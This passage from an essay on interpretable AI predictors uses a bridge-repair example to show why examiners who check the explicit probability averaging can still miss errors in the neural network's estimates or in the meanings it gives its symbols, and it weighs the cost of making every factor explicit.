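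Suppose the question is whether a bridge will need major repairs within five years, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the cables are corroded". The network puts the chance of corrosion at 30%, and the chance of repairs at 80% with corrosion and 10% without. The average is

0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Twenty such statements have over a million combinations of true and false, so the predictor would average over a sample of them. With 100 independent samples, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points, and quadrupling the number of samples halves it.

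An examiner could check all of this arithmetic and still know little about whether the answer is right. If the network had put the chance of corrosion at 10%, the same correct calculation would have given 17%. More samples would not reduce an error in the network's estimate, or help if the Explainer never proposed the explanation that mattered.

Marra and colleagues describe a similar limit in systems that attach explicit logic to a neural network. One can trace how the logic used its symbols, but not how the network produced them. The symbols may not mean what their names suggest. In one of their examples, a driving system learns to label pedestrians as red lights because it has to stop for both. The mistake does no harm until someone reuses the labels in an ambulance, which may cross a red light but must still stop for a pedestrian. In the bridge example, the network might use "the cables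 are corroded" to mean "the bridge is old". Its forecasts would be fairly good except for old bridges with new cables.

Bengio and colleagues' design offers some protection against this, because the same statement appears in many questions, and evidence from all of them should help determine its meaning. An examiner can also test whether the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1, and whether the direct answer roughly matches the averaged one. A network could pass both tests and still be consistently wrong, so examiners would also need to compare its forecasts with known outcomes.

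Using a known algorithm for the averaging probably loses little capability, and may even add some. Bengio and colleagues give the example of a proof sketch, which can justify more confidence in a conjecture than a network's immediate guess. The loss becomes severe if the judging of statements also has to be legible, because the designers would then have to replace the network with explicit factors. Exact inference over a large set of factors can be intractable even when every factor is correct.

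They would also have to write the factors. Even Wikidata, one of the largest collections of explicit facts, has gaps that UltRAG needed a neural network to fill. UltRAG also has no built-in way to handle questions about time, and a predictor would need one to forecast the consequences of an action.
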